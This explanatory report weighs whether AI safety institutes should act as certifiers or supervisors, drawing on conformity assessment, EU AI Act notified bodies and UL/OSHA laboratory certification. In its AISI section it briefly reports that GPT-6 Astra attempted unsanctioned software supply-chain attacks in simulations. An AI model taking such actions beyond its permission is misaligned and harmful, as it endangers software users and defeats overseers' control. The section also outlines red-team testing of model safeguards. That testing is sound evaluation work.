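# AI Safety Institutes as Certifiers Rather Than Supervisors

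## What do certifiers and supervisors do, and what do AI safety institutes do today?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. Britain set up the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards that does not regulate. CAISI also began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

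Most AI safety institutes cannot compel anyone to do anything. UK AISI, for example, tests the models that companies agree to share with it. One proposal for giving the institutes a firmer role is to make them supervisors, public authorities that watch firms continuously and can demand information, order changes and impose penalties, as bank supervisors do. The rival proposal is to make them certifiers, which check products or organisations against written requirements and formally confirm which ones meet them. Regulators, courts and buyers then decide how to treat those with and without a certificate.

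Both roles are much older than AI. In product safety, several organisations share the work, and the certifier proposal would copy their division of labour.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Specialists distinguish between words such as "test", "audit" and "certify", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Their reference is *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually called ISO/IEC 17000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly.

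Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. It can apply to a product, a process, a design, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation. A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in a document such as a law, a standard or a technical specification, and it can be detailed or general. A standard here is a document in which a recognised body sets out such requirements or the methods for checking them.

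Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A technician who measures how hot a surface gets has carried out a test, even if nobody has decided how hot is too hot. An inspector examines an object and also determines whether it meets requirements. These can be detailed, or they can be general, in which case the inspector relies on professional judgement. An auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC add that these requirements must be settled before the audit starts, since otherwise the auditor would not know what information to look for. Audits often cover companies' management systems, meaning the way companies organise and control their work.

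Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

The phrase "third party" also has an exact meaning. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object assesses it, as when a manufacturer tests its own goods. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the object assesses it, as when a hotel chain tries out appliances before ordering them. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. Independence from the provider depends on control, so a consultant from a separate company who works under the manufacturer's control is still doing first-party work. A certifier paid by the manufacturer can be a third party, provided the manufacturer has no authority over it. ISO/IEC treat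 bias and conflicts of interest separately, under the heading of impartiality, so a body can meet the definition of independence and still have reasons to be lenient.

### From standard to recall: an electric kettle

EU legislators require electrical equipment, such as a kettle, to be safe, but they leave most of the engineering to standards. Committees of experts, many from manufacturers and testing houses, write those standards. The main series for household appliances is IEC 60335, which has a general part and a further part for appliances that heat liquids. For a kettle, the committee decides how much current may leak to a surface the user can touch, how hot the handle may become, and what has to happen when someone switches the kettle on with no water in it.

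The manufacturer then sends samples to a laboratory. Technicians measure the leakage current, boil the kettle dry and record each reading beside its limit. The laboratory vouches for the measurements but has no say in whether the kettle goes on sale.

If the manufacturer wants a certificate, it applies to a certifier, which may run its own laboratory or rely on another laboratory's report. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the testing reviews the file and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, the certifier issues the certificate and usually a licence to print its mark on the product. In many schemes, the certifier's inspectors also visit the factory from time to time to check whether new kettles still match the sample. If they do not, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

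EU law does not require this outside checking for an ordinary kettle. The manufacturer may do its own assessment, known as first-party assessment, then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. Some manufacturers buy a certificate anyway because retailers want one. For certain riskier products, the law requires an assessment by a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has designated for the task.

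The certifier's credibility depends in turn on accreditation. Each EU country relies on a single national accreditation body, whose assessors examine the certifier's staff and procedures and watch its people at work. The accreditor decides whether the certifier is competent for a particular kind of job and makes no decision about the kettle. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system. The United States has private accreditors that work to the same international documents. One is the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) that accredits both laboratories and product certifiers, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*.

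Those documents contain the requirements for the checkers themselves. The main ones are these:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services; CEN-CENELEC prefer it for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17011 is for accreditation bodies.

Once the kettle is in the shops, it is subject to checks by the market surveillance authority, a public body that has no contract with the manufacturer. Its officers can take a kettle from a shelf, have a laboratory test it and demand the manufacturer's technical file. If the kettle is dangerous, the authority can order the manufacturer to correct it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from buyers. The manufacturer also has a legal duty to act when it learns of a danger, so a recall may begin without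 an order.

The authority can also act against a kettle that meets the standard. Suppose the lid tends to spring open in a way the committee never considered, and steam scalds several people. The certificate was accurate, because the kettle satisfied every clause. The authority may still order the kettle off the market, since the law requires safety and the standard is only a recognised way of showing it. A certifier in this case can warn its client and press the committee to revise the standard, but it cannot fail a product on a requirement the standard doesn't contain.

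### What each can do that the other cannot

A market surveillance authority monitors products, whereas a supervisor in the full sense monitors firms. Bank supervisors follow a bank's accounts throughout the year, question its managers, and can require it to hold more capital before anything goes wrong. The table compares a public supervisor with a certifier that has no public powers.

| | Supervisor | Certifier |
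|---|---|---|
| Information | Can demand it, on pain of a penalty, from any firm in its remit | Can ask its applicants and clients, and refuse a certificate if they hold back |
| Stopping a product | Can order changes, suspension or withdrawal where the law allows | Can withdraw its own certificate and mark |
| Penalties | Can impose them or seek them in court | Has none |
| Dangers outside the standard | Can act on them | Can judge only against stated requirements |
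| Burden of proof | Usually needs legal grounds before it intervenes | Can say no until the applicant has shown conformity |
| Requirements stricter than the law | Cannot normally enforce them | Can certify against them if a client wishes |
| Reach | Ends with its jurisdiction | Can extend abroad, where other countries recognise the certificate |

The first four rows favour the supervisor, and they are the ones that matter once harm is under way. The row on burden of proof favours the certifier. A supervisor that suspects a problem generally needs some proof before it can interfere with a lawful business, whereas a certifier can wait for evidence that the applicant must pay to produce. This is a considerable advantage when outsiders find a technology hard to examine.

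However, this is an advantage only if somebody needs the certificate. A refusal does a company little harm if the law doesn't require a certificate and its customers and insurers don't care whether it has one. A legislature can also give one agency both sets of powers in the table, and some licensing authorities already combine them by forbidding the sale of a product until they have approved it.

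### What AI safety institutes do

UK AISI has described its role more than once, and its position has hardly changed on the main point. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and helping governments, companies and researchers exchange information. The document also states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for decisions to release one.

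The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated all of this when it set out its approach to evaluations that February. It added that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and that it gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. It called itself a "secondary check" and a supplementary layer of oversight, in a field with virtually no established standards of best practice. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that the institute did not name the models it had tested when it published a round of results that May.

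The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, says that the science is too nascent for independent evaluations to serve as "certification", meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It does not reject that role in principle.

The same paper describes how testers evaluate a model. They ask it sets of questions and grade the answers with another AI model, calibrated against human experts. They also give the model software tools and set it tasks, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. Domain experts try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards. In the most laborious studies, researchers compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools, such as internet search, to see how much difference the model makes.

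Because time is short before a release, the institute was piloting a tiered system of testing. Light, automated tests cover many areas within a week or two. If they suggest a marked rise in a worrying capability, testers move on to manual work and new methods of attack. A large jump or a troubling result at that stage can lead to full expert probing over several weeks. The testers therefore choose each step based on what they have just found, whereas a technician testing a kettle works through a fixed list of clauses.

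By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The summaries in its *Updates on AISI's work* show the kind of findings it reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from end to end. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that AISI and CAISI evaluated together in July 2026, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These findings describe or compare models, but none of them is a pass-or-fail judgment.

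According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the results inform policy, feed into the institute's regular dealings with AI companies and national security bodies, and help companies decide about deployment. Their influence on a company depends on whether it chooses to listen.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute moved closer to writing standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Helping to write a standard is a step towards a certification scheme, but the expert who helps to write a requirement need not be the one who checks compliance, and the institute did not propose to check anyone against the resulting standards.

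### Why an evaluation report is not a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* divides the work into six functions: selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance. For the kettle, this means choosing the samples, measuring them, reviewing the evidence, deciding whether it shows conformity, issuing the certificate, and checking later that it still holds. An AI safety institute does the first two when it selects a model and a set of tasks and determines how the model performs. Its staff may also review that work thoroughly and test a later version of the model. But they don't decide whether the model conforms or issue an attestation, because there is no agreed requirement for it to meet.

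Certifying a model would require a standard for judging test results, as well as a formal sign-off. Finding that a model can complete a simulated cyber-attack is informative, but it does not yet count against the model, because the same skill helps defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the capabilities it measures often have both harmful and beneficial uses. Somebody would have to decide how much of the skill is acceptable, for which users, and with which safeguards. Until then, a reader can learn from the report that one model is more capable than another, but not whether either is acceptable.

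Exploratory testing also gives weak support for a certificate, which buyers tend to read as assurance that a model is safe, even when its wording is narrower. Testers who get a model to do something dangerous have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may not have found the right way to bring it out. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to be reaching the limit of what a determined user could extract.

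Certifiers and AI safety institutes also differ in secrecy, though this difference is less decisive than it may appear. The AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results, whereas a kettle manufacturer can buy and read the whole standard. Yet examiners keep their questions secret and can still award qualifications, because candidates can see the syllabus. An institute could likewise publish its requirements and keep the test items secret, but at present there are no published requirements.

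UK AISI's status as a third party is also less clear than its use of the term suggests. It is independent of the developers, but it is a directorate of a government department, and ISO/IEC 17000 classes regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users' interests. An institute that tests models on behalf of the public might also be a second party. This would not make its measurements less accurate, but it would matter for certification, which is third-party work by definition.

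None of these obstacles has to be permanent. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was already working on capability thresholds, which are particular abilities that signal severe risk and should trigger specified precautions. It hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. Those definitions would be close to a stated requirement, and a body that tested models against them would be doing conformity assessment in the ordinary sense. Requirements for the precautions may take longer. In late November 2026 the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

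The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) restates that UK AISI is not a regulator and identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Several require a body with public powers: there is no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. A certifier could fill another gap, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The first gap listed is the absence of any definition of acceptable harm. The committee assigns decisions about acceptable risk to the government, accountable to Parliament, and a certifier would have no standard to certify against until the government made those decisions.

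## How do EU notified bodies work, and what does the AI Act ask of them?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the EU's product-safety system, which already covers goods such as kettles, to some AI systems. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and requires much less of the rest. A high-risk system must be assessed against these requirements before it goes on sale, sometimes by a notified body but often by the company that built it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, need no such assessment or certificate. Instead, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that develop them.

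### The product-safety system behind the Act

The Act follows the New Legislative Framework. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces this framework to two EU laws of 2008. One is a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance. The other is a template for product laws, with standard definitions and a menu of assessment procedures. In laws built on the template, legislators set broad safety goals, called essential requirements, and leave the detail to standards.

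The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. Makers may ignore the standard, but they then have to prove conformity in some other way.

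The template has eight assessment procedures, called modules and labelled A to H. In Module A, the maker does all the checking. In Module B, a notified body examines a specimen of the product. In Module H, a notified body approves the maker's quality system and audits it afterwards. Legislators choose modules for each kind of product based on its hazards.

When a notified body has done the assessment, its identification number appears beside the CE mark, but the mark is still the maker's own statement. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists the corresponding duties for AI providers, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. Providers must keep the declaration of conformity for ten years, and many must also enter the system in an EU database before selling it.

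### Which AI systems need a notified body

An AI system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product already covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve a purpose in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A provider in a listed area can avoid the classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

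Article 43 determines who assesses each kind of system. The table also gives the dates from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
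| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the seven other listed areas, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Depends on the product's own law; often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Depends on the sector's own rules | Varies by sector |
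| General-purpose AI models | Nobody; the AI Office supervises their providers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore assesses itself, and no outsider has to review the assessment before the software reaches employers. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the three checks the company must make: it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the software's technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation.

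In biometrics, a provider must use a notified body when harmonised standards don't exist or when it has not followed them in full. The Commission can also fill gaps in the standards with its own "common specifications". Once the standards or the specifications cover all the requirements, a provider that follows them may assess itself. The duty to use a notified body is therefore partly a stopgap, and notified bodies will have less compulsory work in this area as the standards improve.

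AI inside a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires third-party assessment, and legislators wrote those laws with other dangers in mind. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this gives too little weight to risks specific to AI, and they doubt that some of those laws' assessment procedures are suited to examining AI. Their article predates the final Omnibus, but the EU kept the mechanism and confirmed that a manufacturer may avoid a notified body where the product's law allows this, if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards or common specifications that also cover the AI Act's requirements.

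### How a body gains and loses its status

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 28*. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. A notifying authority may not carry out conformity assessments itself, so a government institute could not both choose the certifiers and compete with them.

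An applicant tells the authority in its own country which assessment activities it can perform and for which types of AI. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one; if not, Article 29 says it may submit other documentary evidence of its competence. Once a state has put a body forward, the Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not.

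The word "notified" refers to this last stage. According to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, notification is the official message telling the Commission and the other member states that a country has verified and designated a body. The message now has to specify the body's scope with codes that the Omnibus introduced, such as one for remote biometric identification and another for AI that processes images and video. Because designation is limited to that scope, a body designated for toys cannot automatically assess face recognition.

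Article 31, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the main requirements for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use such systems where its own operations need them. They also may not do anything that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy.

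The rules on competence are less specific. A body must always have sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's requirements. It may hire outside experts, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work. The article sets no minimum number of staff and no examination for assessors, so the standard depends largely on how strictly each national authority interprets "sufficient". The body must also keep clients' information confidential and carry liability insurance.

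These requirements do not exclude a public body. Article 31 waives the insurance requirement if the member state accepts liability or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. But a notified body must have its own legal personality, which a directorate inside a ministry usually lacks. The ban on conflicting work would also be awkward for an AI safety institute that helps a developer improve its safeguards and is later asked to assess the result.

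After designation, the national authority continues to monitor the body. If the body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is. Under *Article 36*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the body then has ten days to tell the affected providers, and the authority secures the body's files and assesses how the failure affects the certificates the body has issued.

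According to the guide *Article 36*, a notified body's certificates generally remain valid when it is suspended if the authority confirms that there is no safety risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problems. If the suspended body can no longer look after the certificates, another must take over within three months. After a withdrawal, certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided the authorities see no risk and another body takes responsibility for the systems. These rules protect providers from losing market access because a notified body failed, but a system may stay on sale for months based on a discredited body's work.

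The Commission provides a check on lenient national authorities. Article 37 requires it to investigate, where necessary, when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. It can ask the member state to act and, if the state does not, suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

### A face-recognition system goes through Annex VII

Suppose a company has built a system that scans faces at the gates of a stadium and compares them with photographs of people banned from matches. This is remote biometric identification, because it identifies people at a distance and without their active involvement. The company has followed only part of the relevant standards, so it must use a notified body. (Data-protection law may restrict such a system too, but that is a separate matter.)

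The company may choose any notified body in the EU with the right codes. It must declare that it has not made the same application to another one, which stops it from trying several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer. Annex VII divides the body's work into two parts. Jacobs and colleagues note that the procedure largely copies Module H1, a version of Module H in which the body examines the product's design as well as the maker's quality system.

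In the first part, assessors examine the company's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data handling and reporting serious incidents. The notified body decides whether these procedures satisfy the Act and gives its reasons.

In the second part, the assessors examine the face-recognition system. They start with the technical documentation and look for evidence that the system meets each of the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They might ask how often the system wrongly matches an innocent visitor, and whether this happens more often to people with darker skin. Where their task requires it, they get full access to the data the company used for training and testing, remotely if necessary. They can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests don't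 satisfy them, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

A notified body can access the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. AI safety institutes work in nearly the opposite order. They start with the model, whose internals a notified body might never examine.

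If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that states its conclusions and any conditions. Article 44 of the Act limits certificates for systems in the Annex III areas to four years, and the body can extend them after a reassessment. The company signs its declaration, applies the CE mark with the body's number, and registers the system.

If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the fault is in the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again. The company can appeal against the refusal or try another notified body. It would have trouble hiding the earlier refusal, because Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

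After a notified body issues a certificate, its assessors audit the company periodically, may enter the premises where it develops and tests its systems, and can run further tests. Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits, which the EU adopted for medical devices after a scandal over faulty breast implants.

The company must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. If it replaces the matching model with a newer one, for example, the notified body decides whether it can approve the change through a supplement to the certificate or whether the system needs a new assessment. If the company also wanted the cameras to detect angry fans, the system would have a new purpose, emotion recognition, which has a separate code. That would be a "substantial modification", and Article 43 requires a new assessment after any such change.

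If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate under Article 44, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The power to force the system off the market stays with the market surveillance authority.

If the buyer is the police, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body. For police systems, this is normally a data-protection authority. The EU thus already has the same public body certify AI systems and enforce the law on them, though only in a narrow and sensitive field.

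### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products. Neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and Parliament approved an amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original August deadline.

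The new dates are fixed. The Commission had wanted to link them to the availability of standards. BSI (2026), a certification group based in Britain that is a notified body for other products, criticised this idea, arguing that companies and certifiers need a date they can plan around.

The delay also lets more systems avoid assessment. A system already lawfully on the market when the rules start to apply needs no certificate until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling one unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The stadium company could therefore launch its system in autumn 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without a notified body ever assessing it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

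Several changes make it easier to become a notified body. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and another product law can make one application and go through one assessment, if the other law provides for this. BSI points out that some laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation, do not. Notified bodies can also reuse documents from earlier designations.

For AI inside products, bodies designated under the older product laws may assess compliance with the AI Act before they are designated under it. Their national authority must already have checked their independence, integrity and competence, and they must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power to assess lasts 18 months, which would end before the rules for such products begin in August 2028. The preamble is not binding, and the article sets only a deadline for applying,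 but the mismatch could cause disputes about what a body may do while it waits for the new designation.

The Commission proposed dropping the provisions that let notified bodies examine training and testing data for AI inside products, but the final law keeps them. BSI had warned that without them, bias and gaps in the data could go undetected. This part of the system no longer covers machinery, so the Commission must write AI requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

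### Are there enough notified bodies?

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act can be checked in NANDO, the Commission's online database. Neither the Omnibus nor BSI's paper gives a figure. Member states have been able to designate bodies since August 2025, but the European Parliament and Council say the delay is partly because national authorities and conformity-assessment arrangements were late.

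According to BSI, authorities approved medical-device bodies before the AI Act existed, so they checked whether staff understood medical devices but not whether they could test a dataset for bias. BSI says it is investing in this expertise, and that uncertainty about dates discourages others from doing the same.

BSI sells conformity assessment, and several of its recommendations would bring it work or lower its costs. It wants notified bodies to have a guaranteed role in assessing systems built on general-purpose models, and it wants authorities to treat an AI designation as an extension of an existing one, so that established bodies need to prove only their new skills. Its remarks about staff are more persuasive, because it has little to gain from admitting that its industry's existing approvals do not demonstrate competence in AI.

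### The AI Office as supervisor and assessor

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, such as documenting their models. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but unlike following a harmonised standard, following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. No notified body is involved, and developers don't need a certificate before release.

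The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. It has the powers of a supervisor and can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

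The Omnibus also gave the Office exclusive responsibility for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in its group, developed. A company's chatbot that runs on its own model is one example. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect a company's offices, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain how its system works. They can impose fines, and a company that does not comply with an order can face a further penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

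A few of these systems will need third-party assessment before sale. Under the Commission's draft, as BSI describes it, the Commission would have organised and carried out these assessments itself, with a provision that the AI Office "may entrust" them to notified bodies. Under the final law, the Office remains responsible for the assessments, but the Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider pays the body directly. The Commission can immediately take the work away from a body that does it badly.

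The EU considered letting its AI supervisor do a certifier's work and decided against it. This affects few systems, mainly biometric ones, because most AI inside products is outside the AI Office's remit and providers in the other listed areas assess themselves. The law does not specify how the Commission should choose among notified bodies, a gap BSI had pointed out in the draft. The separation between supervisor and certifier also does not extend to the general-purpose models themselves. The only outside examiners the Act provides for those models are the AI Office's own evaluators and any experts the Office appoints.

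## How do Underwriters Laboratories and other American testing laboratories work?

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best-known American certifier of product safety. It does much the same work as an EU notified body, but it began without government authority. Fire insurers wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to start a fire, and UL grew out of the tests they asked for. Federal rules began to rely on UL and its competitors only much later.

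### From the Chicago World's Fair to billions of marks

In 1893 the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago drew crowds with a display of 100,000 electric lamps. Fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the Palace of Electricity, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, and the city's fire insurance authorities asked William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, for help. None of the fires became a disaster. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair showed that people could use alternating current safely.

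Brady writes in *129 Years* that Merrill then opened a small laboratory in downtown Chicago with $350 of equipment. He signed his first test report, on a non-combustible insulating material, on 24 March 1894. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now* gives the laboratory's early name as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, under the insurers' national board. "Underwriter" is another word for an insurer. Insurers had a strong interest in accurate tests because they paid for the damage when wiring failed.

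The laboratory published its first standard in 1903, nine years after that first report. Until then, it tested products without a published standard of its own, roughly as AI safety institutes do now.

By 1998 more than 14 billion UL marks a year were appearing on new products, and UL's staff had developed over 600 safety standards. UL was still a non-profit. Insurers had created it, but fees from the companies whose products it tested now supported it.

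### How UL certifies a product

UL certifies a product by the steps described for the kettle. If the samples pass its tests, UL lists the product in a public directory and licenses the manufacturer to print the UL mark. Because the mark is UL's trademark, UL can withdraw the licence from a manufacturer that breaks its terms.

Factory visits can reveal whether a manufacturer has since switched to a cheaper plastic or a thinner wire. An October 2019 directive from the federal workplace safety agency requires recognised laboratories to make these visits unannounced (FM Approvals, *OSHA mandates unannounced audits*, 2020).

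UL has long written many of the standards it tests against. Engineers who see products fail are well placed to improve a standard, but a laboratory can also win business from the standards it writes. Interference Technology's *NRTL Program* notes that, because so many standards carry UL's name, many people wrongly believe only UL can grant approval.

### Why manufacturers want the mark

UL has no public powers, so its refusal to certify a product matters only because other organisations act on it. An insurer may charge more for a building full of uncertified equipment, or decline to cover it. Some insurers run their own certifiers. FM Approvals, for example, belongs to the commercial property insurer FM. Retailers often want a certification mark too, partly because an injured customer may sue the shop as well as the manufacturer.

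Building and electrical codes add legal force to certification. Many state and local governments have adopted the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules, and a local inspector can reject an installation that contains unapproved equipment. Local governments generally decide how far to accept a laboratory's certificates, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. OSHA's own rules are the clearest example of a law that relies on private certifiers.

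### OSHA's recognised laboratories

OSHA requires certification for 39 types of product used at work, including many kinds of electrical equipment. Private organisations that OSHA recognises as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs) do the testing. OSHA set up the programme in 1988 and recognised the first laboratory a year later. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, applies only where another section of OSHA's rules uses the term, so it does not by itself require any product to be certified.

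A laboratory must show OSHA that it can test products against the relevant standards, control the use of its mark and inspect actual production. It must be completely independent of the products' manufacturers and vendors, and of the employers who have to use certified equipment. It also needs effective procedures for reporting findings and handling complaints. OSHA's staff review the application and generally visit the laboratory. The agency then publishes a preliminary finding, allows 30 days for public comment and announces its decision.

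Recognition lasts five years and covers only the standards and sites that OSHA has approved. A laboratory must do all the testing itself unless it has further permission to use other people's results. OSHA regularly audits laboratories and charges for its assessments. These reviews do find faults. When OSHA recognised a testing site in Norway in October 2026, Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) reported that a visit the year before had found some nonconformances, which the company had since dealt with.

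OSHA accepts suitable test standards from standards organisations rather than writing its own, and removes them from laboratories' scopes once those organisations have withdrawn them, as Lab Manager describes. It also stresses that recognising a laboratory does not mean endorsing the equipment that laboratory certifies.

OSHA enforces the certification requirement against employers. Its inspectors can check a workshop's machines for a recognised laboratory's mark, and the agency can penalise the business if the mark is missing. The CE mark does not meet the requirement, because it records the manufacturer's own declaration. OSHA has no authority to make manufacturers seek certification, but those that want to sell to American employers have good reason to.

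A legislature could copy this for AI by requiring buyers such as hospitals or government departments to use only certified systems. It would not have to regulate the developer. But such a rule would do nothing about a model that is dangerous before anyone buys it, or one that criminals use.

OSHA also makes exceptions for products that do not suit mass certification. If no recognised laboratory certifies a given kind of equipment, another public authority may inspect it under the electrical code. If equipment is custom-made for one customer, the manufacturer may determine that it is safe, as long as the employer keeps the test data available to OSHA.

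### What competition does

UL was once the only approved certifier, according to Interference Technology. Intertek, a UL competitor, reports in *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) that by January 2020 manufacturers could choose among 19 recognised laboratories. A manufacturer can ask several laboratories for a price and a timetable, and a slow or expensive laboratory can lose the job.

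OSHA treats all laboratories recognised for the same standard as capable of certifying to it. It does not compare their experience, equipment or methods. An employer who needs a certified machine can therefore accept any recognised mark, and gains nothing under OSHA's rules from a stricter laboratory. Competition on price and speed is useful if every laboratory is good enough. If one is lax, its leniency may attract clients, and OSHA's audits have to catch it. (Researchers have studied how payment by the inspected company affects inspectors, a subject for a later section.)

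Laboratories may accept one another's test results but don't have to. OSHA calls this a business decision for each laboratory, so a manufacturer that changes certifier may have to pay for some tests again.

### How independent is a laboratory's owner?

OSHA's requirement of complete independence can be hard to apply. The agency spent years on a dispute that followed the 2005 takeover of Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, by the certification group Bureau Veritas. The group's largest shareholder was Wendel, a French investment company that also owned part of Legrand, a maker of electrical products. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014) describes the dispute.

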